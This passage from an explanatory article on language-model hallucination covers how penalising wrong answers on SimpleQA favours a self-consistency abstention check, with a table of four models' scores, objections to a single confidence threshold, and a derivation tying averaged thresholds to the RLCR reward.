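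### Stating the penalty

The 2026 paper also tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces false statements. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows results with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Score with errors at −1, plain question | Score with errors at −1, penalty stated |
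|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so ranking models by accuracy discourages its use. Penalizing wrong answers favors the check instead, even when the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the question also raises all four models' scores without the check, because the models can adjust how often they abstain. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

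The paper also reports that the check helps when the instructions state that errors carry no penalty. In that case, however, the second step selects the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain comes from a different method.

### Objections to the threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows one on a test may still guess in ordinary conversation. A single penalty treats a wrong acronym the same as a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstained leaves no room for hedged answers such as "I would guess". A benchmark could instead set a different, unannounced penalty for each question to test whether a model can judge how serious an error is. But the harms are hard to assess, and the 2025 paper argues that developers would struggle to agree on the penalties.

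Another objection is that a few thresholds test only a small part of calibration. With $t = 0.5$, a model loses nothing by having a confidence of 0.99 in answers that are right 70% of the time, since it should answer those questions anyway. More thresholds would close the gap. An equivalent form of the rule gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. If a model answers whenever its confidence $c$ exceeds $t$, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

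$$\int_0^c z\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = \frac{1 + z - (c-z)^2}{2}$$

This is the RLCR reward, apart from the constants. A benchmark that draws a new threshold for each question would therefore reward accurate confidence over the whole range, if the model follows the instructions. A model that ignores the stated threshold would score badly even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated, so testers would still need to measure confidence directly to distinguish this failure from poor calibration.
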